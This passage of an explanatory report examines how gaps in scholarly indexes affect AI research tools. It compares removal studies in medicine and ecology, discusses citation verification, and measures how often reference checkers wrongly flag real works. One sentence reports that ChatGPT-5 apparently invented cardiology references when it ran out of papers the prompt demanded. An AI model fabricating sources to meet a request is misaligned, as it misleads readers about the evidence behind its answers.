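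In a second experiment, the models had to choose between one relevant and one irrelevant document. They made more mistakes when the relevant document was in a foreign language and the irrelevant one was in English, sometimes citing the English one. When the question was in another language, the models tended to favour documents in that language.

The results may not apply directly to research tools. The models date from 2024 and 2025, the main experiment used everyday questions from Reddit, and the foreign documents were machine translations. A tool that reads only the English abstract of a foreign-language paper would also have no basis for treating it differently from an English one.

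There is much less evidence on whether tools favour papers from particular regions. A ranking that rewards citations and journal reputation probably puts Colombian or Nigerian journals at a disadvantage, even when they publish in English. But none of these tests compares equally relevant papers from different countries within one index. Asta would be a good place to start, because Ai2 publishes a list of the papers Asta cites, which had reached 2.1 million by October 2025. Researchers could compare the countries and languages of the cited papers with those of papers on the same topics in Semantic Scholar.

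## Does the missing literature change the answers?

In clinical medicine, the missing literature usually doesn't change the answer. When researchers removed the non-English papers from existing health reviews, the conclusions changed in at most about 6% of the reviews. There is much less evidence for ecology, but in one case leaving out Japanese papers reversed the result. All of these reviews were done by people. Nobody seems to have widened an AI tool's index to see whether its answers change.

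### When an omission matters

A systematic review tries to find every study on a question, and a meta-analysis combines the results into one average, usually giving more weight to more precise studies. Let *A* be the average result of the studies in an index, *M* the average of the missing ones, and *w* the share of the total weight that the missing studies would carry. The average across all the studies is (1 − *w*)*A* + *wM*, so leaving out the missing studies shifts the result by *w*(*A* − *M*).

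Because the shift is a product, the missing studies have to carry a lot of weight and also differ from the others. Suppose that the indexed trials of water tank covers find an average reduction in mosquito larvae of 50% (the numbers are fictional):

| Weight of missing trials | Their average reduction | Average of all trials | Shift from leaving them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 49.75% | 0.25 points |
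| 5% | 10% | 48% | 2 points |
| 40% | 45% | 48% | 2 points |
| 40% | 10% | 34% | 16 points |

A health department deciding whether to buy covers could ignore the first three omissions, but the fourth might change its decision.

Missing studies can also matter even if they don't change the average. With less data, the estimate is less certain, and a result that was statistically significant may no longer be. If the index has none of the relevant studies, there is no average to calculate.

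The formula is only a rough guide to AI tools, which typically summarise a few highly ranked papers without calculating weights. A missing trial could affect such a summary either more or less than its size warrants.

### Removing papers from medical reviews

In *Excluding non-English publications from evidence-syntheses did not change conclusions*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues started with 59 randomly chosen reviews from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care. None had restricted its search by language. The researchers removed the 31 of 1,281 studies whose only or main publication wasn't in English, then recalculated the main results. Statistical significance changed for two outcomes. The reviews' authors said they would have drawn the same conclusions, though with less certainty.

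That gives a rate of zero changed conclusions, but the estimate is imprecise. Its upper limit is 0.6% in the text of the researchers' poster but 6% in the chart, and 6% is about right for zero cases in 59. Only 16 of the reviews lost a study, so the other 43 couldn't have changed. For reviews that depend partly on non-English studies, zero changes in 16 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%.

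Other work also finds small effects. *Restricting evidence syntheses of interventions to English-language publications* (Dobrescu, Nussbaumer and colleagues, 2021) combined five earlier studies and found that leaving out non-English publications changed the statistical significance of 23 of 259 meta-analyses (9%). Most of these results lost their significance, but the reviews' conclusions stayed the same. The GRADE Working Group (2021), which develops methods for rating medical evidence, pointed out that the effect seems larger in complementary and alternative medicine, perhaps because more of that research isn't in English.

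Hausner, Sturtz and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account in *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports*. They examined 70 reports in which a German government-appointed institute assessed medical treatments and tests. Of the 2,328 publications in the reports, 126 were not in English. Removing them changed at least one conclusion in four reports, which is 6% of all the reports and 11% of the 38 that used any non-English publication.

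Across the four reports, 13 conclusions changed. In 12 of these, removing the papers left no usable data, so the institute could no longer conclude anything. The other concerned machines that move a patient's shoulder after surgery. Two studies, one in English and one in German, had conflicting results about the machines' effect on pain. With the German study removed, the English one gave a hint that the machines helped.

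By contrast, a report on laser treatment for an enlarged prostate included six studies of symptoms after three months. The one in Chinese carried 16.1% of the weight, but removing it did not change the conclusion, because the studies consistently found no significant difference.

Since September 2018, the institute has searched only for papers in English and German. In two of the four affected reports, including the one on shoulder machines, the papers that mattered were all in German, so the institute would still find them.

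### What these studies can't remove

Like the coverage tests based on clinical guidelines, these studies include only papers that reviewers had already found. *The prevalence of and factors associated with inclusion of non-English language studies* cites an assessment of 300 Cochrane reviews, of which 27% openly excluded non-English studies and only 15% included any.

The missing share could be far above 2% on some medical topics. *Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke* (Todhunter-Brown, Sellers and colleagues, 2025) searched a Chinese database as well as the usual Western ones, and 133 of the 267 trials it included took place in China. Many of those may have appeared in English, but an index with poor coverage of Chinese journals could still miss a substantial part of the evidence. Whether that would change the conclusion depends on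 how much the missing trials differ from the rest.

Adding missing studies doesn't always make an answer more accurate. In the German reports, ten non-English studies changed a conclusion, and the institute rated all ten as having a high risk of bias. So although the shoulder study changed the conclusion, it may not have made it more accurate.

Language is also an imperfect proxy for coverage. The removal studies don't test what happens when an index lacks English-language Nigerian journals or health ministry reports.

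### A result that changed direction

Konno, Akasaka and colleagues (2020), in *Ignoring non-English-language studies may bias ecological meta-analyses*, looked for meta-analyses with at least ten results from English papers and ten from Japanese ones. They found four:

| Question | English results | Japanese results | Effect of leaving out the Japanese results |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does abandoning rice fields affect biodiversity? | 11 | 47 | The average changes from negative to positive |
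| How does light affect the lifespan of evergreen leaves? | 100 | 34 | The average effect is 7% stronger |
| How does thinning a forest affect ground plants? | 41 | 24 | No significant difference between languages |
| How does thinning a forest affect saplings? | 26 | 15 | The average effect is 29% smaller, but the difference between languages isn't significant |

Someone who read only the English papers would conclude that abandoning rice fields is good for wildlife, but the full set of studies suggests the opposite. All the studies took place in Japan, but the English and Japanese papers covered different species. The Japanese papers supplied all 13 results on amphibians and fish and 27 of the 30 on plants, groups that have been badly harmed by abandonment. Once Konno and colleagues adjusted for the type of species, the difference between the languages was no longer significant. The English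 papers weren't necessarily wrong about the species they studied, but those species did not represent the others well.

The leaf results are harder to explain this way, because papers in English reported stronger effects even among studies done in Japan. Researchers may send their most striking results to English-language journals and publish weaker ones at home.

Four meta-analyses are very few. The statistical tests also treated results from the same paper as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are. For example, the 34 Japanese leaf results came from only two papers. The independence assumption doesn't affect the averages, so the change of direction for rice fields still stands.

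### More species and more places

*Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues, 2021), a much larger study, measured what non-English papers add to the evidence on conservation, but not whether they change its conclusions. Native speakers screened 419,679 papers in 16 languages and found 1,234 that tested a conservation measure, compared with 4,412 in an existing database of English papers.

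The studies in English papers took place in 952 grid squares, each covering two degrees of latitude and two of longitude. Non-English papers added 238 squares, an increase of 25%. They also provided evidence on 217 more bird species (an increase of 32%), 64 more mammals (9%) and nine more amphibians (5%).

One of the papers, written in Spanish, tested whether guard dogs could reduce conflict between poor livestock farmers in northern Patagonia and predators such as the endangered Andean mountain cat. Without this paper, a tool might have to rely on studies of other predators in other countries.

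In 10 of the 16 languages, the extra studies tended to have less reliable designs than those in English, although studies in Spanish and Portuguese were about as good. For some species, a weak local study may be the only evidence, and a reader then has to decide whether it is a better guide than a strong study of another species.

Human reviewers miss much of this literature too. According to *Spanish-language text classification for environmental evidence synthesis using multilingual pre-trained models*, over 60% of the reviews in the journal Environmental Evidence searched only for papers in English. An AI tool with the same gap may be no worse than the reviews its users would otherwise read.

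### Why medicine and ecology differ

Part of the contrast comes from how researchers chose their samples. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues sampled medical reviews at random, and most contained few or no non-English studies. Konno and colleagues selected meta-analyses with many Japanese results, so the missing share was certain to be large. They had started with 40 ecology papers, but 36 of these used only English studies, so excluding Japanese studies would not have changed their results.

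The effect of missing studies also depends on the field. A drug trial tests a treatment on one species under controlled conditions, and researchers usually hope the result will apply to patients elsewhere. If several trials published in English agree, one more in Korean will probably agree with them. Ecologists combine studies of many species and habitats, so an average can depend heavily on which species and habitats they include. They also often need evidence about a particular place.

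Public health also has both general and local questions. Trials from Thailand or Mexico may be good evidence on whether a tank cover keeps mosquitoes out, which is a fairly general question. But the missing Spanish-language survey may be the only study that shows whether water tanks are the main source of dengue mosquitoes in one Colombian city. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues warn that their results don't apply to public health or diagnostic tests.

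Missing literature probably changes the answers most in law, since a study of land titles in Kenya can't be used to work out what Colombian law requires. In education the effect is likely to be mixed, because some findings about how children learn apply across countries while others depend on a country's schools. These expectations are reasonable, but there seem to be no comparable removal studies in either field.

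### The missing test of AI tools

The closest experiments used Wikipedia instead of a scholarly index. In *CroSearch-R1*, Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model a collection of articles in English, French, Arabic and Thai, then removed one language at a time. Removing French, Arabic or Thai had little effect on answers to English questions, but removing English made answers in the other three languages much worse.

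This suggests that people who ask in English lose little when other languages are missing, but the test used general-knowledge questions, which English Wikipedia covers unusually well. The result could be different for a question about a Colombian city's water tanks. Qi and colleagues also found that other retrieval methods performed worse as they added languages, apparently because the extra documents interfered with the model's answers, so a wider index could make a badly designed tool less accurate.

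In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked models who controls disputed territories such as Ceuta, a Spanish city that Morocco claims. They asked each question in the languages of the rival claimants and measured how often the answers matched. The model Command-R scored 64.2 out of 100 with no documents, 74.3 with articles in the language of the question, and 78.7 with articles in all the relevant languages. Widening the sources evidently changed some answers, but a model can be consistently wrong, so the higher score doesn't prove the new answers were better.

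Research on AI-written reviews hasn't shown whether the missing literature changes the answers. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested a system that screened only English papers, and the evaluation didn't cover meta-analysis or the writing of the final review.

A direct test would need two versions of an index, one complete and one with a particular literature removed. The same tool would answer the same questions from both. Several features would make the results easier to interpret:

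- **Known cases:** the questions should include some where the missing papers matter, such as rice fields and shoulder machines, and some where they don't, such as prostate lasers.
- **Repeated runs:** because answers vary by chance, researchers would have to ask each question many times with each index.
- **A random removal:** a third index should lack an equal number of randomly chosen papers on the same topics, to separate the effect of losing a particular literature from that of having fewer papers.
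- **Forced reading:** in a fourth version, researchers would give the missing papers directly to the model. If the answer changed only then, the tool's search would be at fault.

Experts who didn't know which index a tool had used would then judge whether its conclusion, its stated certainty or the places the conclusion applied to had changed. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) offers a partial starting point, with 284 questions based on the conclusions of 100 medical reviews. A test with only medical questions would probably understate how much the gaps matter in other fields.

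Even if a model were made to read the missing literature, its answers might change little. Models cite foreign-language documents less accurately than English ones, and Ki and colleagues found that the difference was largest when the document was in the middle of the model's input.

### Which error does more harm?

An invented reference is always a mistake, while most omitted papers would have changed nothing, but omissions are harder to detect. Searching for an invented reference's title usually reveals within minutes that the work doesn't exist. A list of 20 real papers looks the same whether the index had all the relevant studies or a fifth of them, and a reader can only find out by searching elsewhere.

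Missing studies are easier to notice when no usable evidence is left, as happened with 12 of the 13 changed conclusions in the German reports. A well-designed tool should then report that it found nothing, and the reader would know to keep looking. The rice-field and shoulder-machine cases are more dangerous because enough studies remained to support an answer, which makes the omissions harder to notice. A language model could also create this problem when no evidence is left, by using evidence about a different city or species without making the substitution clear.

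Whether invented references or missing papers do more harm therefore depends partly on whether the reader checks references. Someone who looks up every reference will catch nearly all the invented ones, so missing papers become the larger risk. Invented references are probably the greater danger for someone who checks nothing and asks an unaided model about a standard medical treatment, because fabrication rates are 10% or more and missing papers have only a small effect in medicine. For a local question, missing papers could be worse even for a reader who checks nothing, because the index may lack the only study that answers it.

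## Can a tool avoid invented references without inheriting the gaps?

A tool can largely avoid both problems. It can search well beyond one index and still cite only works that exist, as long as it doesn't treat a work's absence from an index as proof that someone invented it. This is hard because software that checks references usually looks them up in the same indexes, so it tends to reject the works that a wider search was meant to bring in.

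A developer can add more indexes, search the open web and check the references afterwards, search in more languages, or tell users what the tool doesn't cover.

### Joining several indexes

Which indexes a tool adds matters more than how many. Scopus and Web of Science together have only 700 entries in the ROAD directory that OpenAlex lacks, so adding both would raise OpenAlex's coverage of the directory by about one percentage point. Regional sources could add much more. OpenAlex may lack up to 111,800 of the publications on African Journals Online (AJOL). It has roughly a tenth of the articles in China's core journals, and Wanfang lists far more of them.

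The benefit of adding an index depends on the topic. Suppose a tool's index holds 30% of the relevant literature and adding a regional index raises this to 90%. If search and screening worked as well as they did for Elicit in Lau and Golder's test, recall would rise from 12% to 35%. In the health reviews Lau and Golder used, a complete index would have added only about three percentage points to recall.

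The easiest sources to add fill the smallest gaps. Latin America's databases are free to copy, but OpenAlex already covers the region fairly well. Of the Chinese databases, Wanfang is a commercial product and CNKI seems to have closed its pages to automated collection from abroad, so a tool would probably need a contract to use either. Even a contract for ordinary searching may not cover AI, since several providers let Primo index their content but keep it out of Primo's AI assistant.

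Joining indexes also creates duplicates. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, looked for every citable version of 997 papers. They found both a preprint and a published version for 45% of the papers on quantum computing, but for only 0.4% of those in medicine. A tool that doesn't merge the versions may present one study as two.

Even one publisher's records can contain duplicates. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education, notes that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) listed one conference's papers twice under different DOIs until 2009. Software that matches records by DOI would miss those duplicates, and it can't match the 54% of AJOL publications that have no DOI.

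A joined index would also include everything in its least selective source, so it would contain OpenAlex's predatory journals and possibly the false deposits on Zenodo. According to Sakai and colleagues, errors in databases such as Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar are a common reason authors accidentally cite false references.

A tool can limit this problem by recording which indexes hold each work. It could show that a paper is in Scopus, in a journal on Peking University Library's core list, or only in an unreviewed repository. Readers would still benefit from editorial selection, but the tool could also include works that no editor has selected.

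Adding indexes should reintroduce few invented references, because a script that checks the model's labels against retrieved records works the same way regardless of how many indexes the records come from.

### Searching the web and checking afterwards

A tool that searches the web isn't limited to an index, but its model may still write references from memory or copy them incorrectly from a page. To test a way to repair such references, Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and authors of 931 papers and asked for a complete reference to each. All three models could search the web, but only 50.9% of their references were correct in every detail. Individual details were correct 92.7% of the time for famous papers and 65.0% for very recent ones.

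The researchers then used clibib, a program that takes a DOI, web address or title and fetches the matching record from a free service connected to the reference manager Zotero. The model compared this record with its own reference and corrected the reference where the two differed. The share of fully correct references rose to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been right.

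A real tool would probably gain less. In this version of the test, clibib apparently started from the address or DOI in the benchmark's own data, which a user's tool wouldn't have. In another version, where the models had to find the identifier themselves, GPT-5 got 69.2% of its references fully correct, up from 46.1% without clibib, and Claude got 70.4%, up from 53.0%. The researchers had also built part of their answer key with clibib, so some errors in its records would have counted as correct. Because every request named a real paper, the test measured metadata errors, not how often models invent whole works.

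When clibib finds nothing, the model keeps its own reference. A real paper that no database holds is therefore not lost, but its reference remains unchecked. In the version where models called the program themselves, 11.1% of lookups found nothing, even though all the papers came from 40 well-known venues such as The Lancet and NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The share would probably be much higher for papers from a Colombian university journal.

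Rao and colleagues built a similar tool, urlhealth, for web addresses. It tries to load each address and, if the page is missing, looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine. The model can then replace the bad addresses. On 435 questions, the share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These results are probably a little optimistic. A separate breakdown classes 2.4% of GPT-5.1's addresses as dead or probably invented, though it may include addresses that the model proposed and later dropped. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of each model's addresses, often because websites blocked it. When the researchers reopened a sample of these with software that behaves like an ordinary browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, the unclassified addresses would add one or two percentage points to the totals.

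Academic publishers are among the sites that most often block automated visits, so the tool is least informative about many of the links that matter most for research. How well the tool works also depends on the model using it. GPT-5 nano, a small model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still didn't work.

Because the Wayback Machine's coverage is uneven, the tool can also label the address of a real page as probably invented.

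Neither study tested whether web search finds more of the literature that indexes lack, and it doesn't necessarily do so. In Undermind's own benchmark, general-purpose models searching the open web found far fewer relevant papers than Undermind's index-based search did.

A better design might count opening a paper as evidence that it exists. If the tool finds the dengue survey on the university journal's website and reads the PDF, it doesn't need Scopus to confirm that the survey exists. It could cite the survey and add that no index has a record of it. Finding the survey listed in a bibliography would not be enough, since invented papers appear in bibliographies too. A paper in a fake journal could still pass this check, so the tool would need some way to judge the website.

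### Searching in more languages

A tool can also translate the question and search in each relevant language, or use a vector search that compares meanings across languages. Either method can find only works already in the index, but the gain can be large. In the test on Érudit's French articles, the best vector search found more than twice as many relevant articles as English keywords did.

A tool that cites only retrieved records should be able to search in more languages without inventing more references. It shouldn't rely on the index's language labels to select papers, since OpenAlex, for example, has mislabelled millions.

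The extra results need careful screening. Amano and colleagues found one usable conservation study for about every 340 non-English papers they screened. Software can do much of the screening, but when Qi and colleagues added languages, the small model they tested gave worse answers with some retrieval methods. A model may also find a foreign-language paper but fail to cite it correctly.

The best choice of languages depends on the question. English will usually be enough for a drug trial, but for dengue in one Colombian city, Spanish is probably more useful than ten other languages combined.

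### Telling users what is missing

The easiest remedy is to tell users what the tool searched and when it found too little. This information has to fit the question, because coverage varies so much between kinds of literature that a single figure would be misleading. The Colombian researcher, for example, might be told that the tool searched only Scopus and found no studies from her city, and that she should also try SciELO and Redalyc.

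Some tools already provide parts of this. Consensus marks citations for which it read only the abstract, but it can do this only for papers it has found. Ex Libris lists the providers missing from Primo's assistant on a help page, which few users are likely to read.

A tool could also compare two searches to estimate how many studies both missed. Suppose one index returns 20 relevant studies and another returns 15, with ten in both. The second index found half of the first one's studies. If it also found half of all the relevant studies, there are about 30 in total. The two searches found 25 different studies between them, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

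This estimate is likely to be too low, because a study that one index lacks is often missing from the other too. A ministry report with no DOI, for example, could be absent from both. The method also produces no estimate if the two searches have no studies in common.

Tools might also invent fewer references if they could report that a search found too little. ChatGPT-5 apparently made up cardiology references because it had run out of papers and the prompt required more. A tool that could stop early would not need to do this.

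Coverage statements don't recover missing papers. They help only if users read them and search elsewhere, and there seems to be no test of whether users do.

### How a check brings the gap back

Suppose a tool searches the whole web and then checks 1,000 references against an index. Five are invented, and 50 are real but missing from the index. Even if the check makes no other mistakes, it will flag 55 references, of which only five (9%) are invented.

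These rates are made up, but they show how much the result depends on what people cite. The other two rows of the table use the same number of invented references with different kinds of literature:

| References checked | Invented | Real but not in the index | Flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from well-indexed medical journals | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 from a mixture of sources | 5 | 50 | 55 | 9% |
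| 1,000 from local journals, books and reports | 5 | 300 | 305 | 1.6% |

If the tool deletes everything it flags, it removes five fakes and 50 real works in the mixed case. An index-grounded tool couldn't have cited those 50 either, so the wider search would have gained nothing. Adding a second index that holds 40 of them would cut the flags from 55 to 15, five of them correct.

Real audits have run into the same problem. When Zhao and colleagues first looked for 111 million references in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, 4.9% of them, or about 5.4 million, had no match. A careless auditor might have counted all of these as invented. Removing items that weren't academic works cut the share to 2.33%, and repairing badly extracted titles cut it to 1.54%.

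They then searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted a reference if it had a clear match there or if several papers had cited a work with the same title. The second rule protects real works that aren't online, but it also lets through an invented reference that enough authors have copied. The team estimated only an overall rate and didn't call individual references fake.

Xu and colleagues did classify individual references. After searching the open web, their software still flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million references in computer science papers. A manual check found that 51.4% of the flagged references were real papers and 19.4% were websites or other non-academic sources. Only 29.2% were invalid, and some of those cited real papers with the wrong title.

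Even the manual check may have been wrong about some references. For example, Xu and colleagues counted a reference to a 2018 paper on hidden circuits in computer hardware as untraceable. They could find the paper only in other papers' bibliographies, but they suggest it may be an internal or restricted document.

Misread PDFs, as well as missing records, can cause false alarms. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of research on language models could not be traced. İlter (2026) withdrew that result in the November 2026 correction, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* The software had misread the PDFs, for example by joining DOIs to the words that followed them. None of the 939 references it had flagged was a confirmed fabrication.

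İlter then took the references from the papers' source files and found 13 fabrications among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%. Besides the fabrications, the 326 doubtful references reviewed by hand included 19 real works that the indexes lacked and 79 items such as blog posts, technical reports and theses. So real but unindexed works slightly outnumbered fabrications even in this field, where software had confirmed 93% of the references. The difference would probably be much larger in history or law.

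### How well do reference checkers work?

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compared five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand, finding 71 real and 33 with problems. The problems ranged from unverifiable works to wrong DOIs, so not all 33 were invented.

| Checker | Main sources it searches | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
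|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Five databases and the web | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | Three broad databases | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | At least nine databases and registries | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | Four databases | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | Three computing and preprint databases | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Every checker wrongly flagged at least 28% of the real references. Nearly a third of the references in this test had problems, far more than in an ordinary paper. Based on this test, if only five in 1,000 references had problems, about one in 100 of RefChecker's flags would be correct.

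The results don't show how many false alarms came from gaps in the databases. Badalova and Mayr also blame badly extracted references and access limits, and they give no separate results for books, non-English works or grey literature. The checker with the narrowest set of databases produced the fewest false alarms, which suggests that its rules for flagging references mattered more than its coverage. But the test used only three documents, so a few unusual references could have changed how the checkers ranked.

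A larger test, *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), shows why those rules matter. It tested 12 language models and a simple DOI lookup on real and altered references. They wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of the real references. The DOI lookup had the lowest rate but caught only 22% of the false references. If 2% of a conference's references were false, one in every six to ten flags from the best checkers would be correct.

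Letting the models look up references helped them catch more false ones, but it also led them to flag more real ones. With a lookup tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 43% of the real references, more than three times its rate without one. Kim and colleagues think the models tended to flag a paper as soon as one database returned no match, although Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv each lack many real papers.

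They recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from every source or a record contradicts it, and having a person check the rest. The biomedical audit in The Lancet followed a similar rule. It searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar before treating a reference as fabricated, according to CIDRAP.

Kim and colleagues also built a two-step checker that passes only uncertain cases to a language model. It caught 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. They regard these figures as a best case because they developed part of the checker alongside the test. Most of the real references were to English papers from five major machine-learning conferences, which the indexes cover very well. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the checker would treat references to a Spanish-language journal.

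Rules that are more cautious about flagging references let more fakes through. Of the 30 fabricated references in *Testing Our Foundations*, 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors, so a check of titles alone would have passed them. Two of the fabrications that İlter found had the correct arXiv number for the real paper they distorted. A checker has to compare authors as well as titles to catch these, but that creates false alarms when the index has the authors wrong.

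### Who bears the cost of a false alarm?

When an AI tool silently deletes a real reference, the reader loses a source and its author loses a citation, probably without either of them noticing.

When a journal or conference runs the check, the author who cited the work comes under suspicion. Kim and colleagues describe a flag as an accusation against a named author. They report that the AI conference ICLR 2026 rejected papers with confirmed fabrications and found that its automated checker had a significant false-alarm rate. Tay explains that arXiv now bans authors for fabricated references, and that after the ban they can post a new paper on arXiv only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it.

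These penalties are for confirmed cases, so a proper investigation should prevent a false flag from leading to one. But Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check their 2,530 flagged references, so a busy editor may ask the author to prove that the work exists instead of investigating.

False alarms probably affect some authors more than others, though nobody seems to have measured this by language or region. Someone who cites Chinese journals, African papers without DOIs or a health ministry's reports is likely to have more references missing from the databases. At the hypothetical rates above, 1,000 references to local sources would produce 300 false alarms, while 1,000 to well-indexed journals would produce five, even if the authors were equally careful.

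Names with accents add to the problem. In the references that the audit of computing education examined closely, the most common apparent error was a mismatch between the ACM's data and the printed paper, often caused by special characters. In one record, the surname "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". A checker that compared authors could mark a correct citation as wrong because of an error in the database.

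Graf, of the publisher Springer Nature, warned in an email quoted by Retraction Watch that references often lack DOIs and that simple detection tools "can produce false positives". Asking the author for a link or a copy would settle many of these cases quickly, since someone who has read an obscure report can usually produce it.
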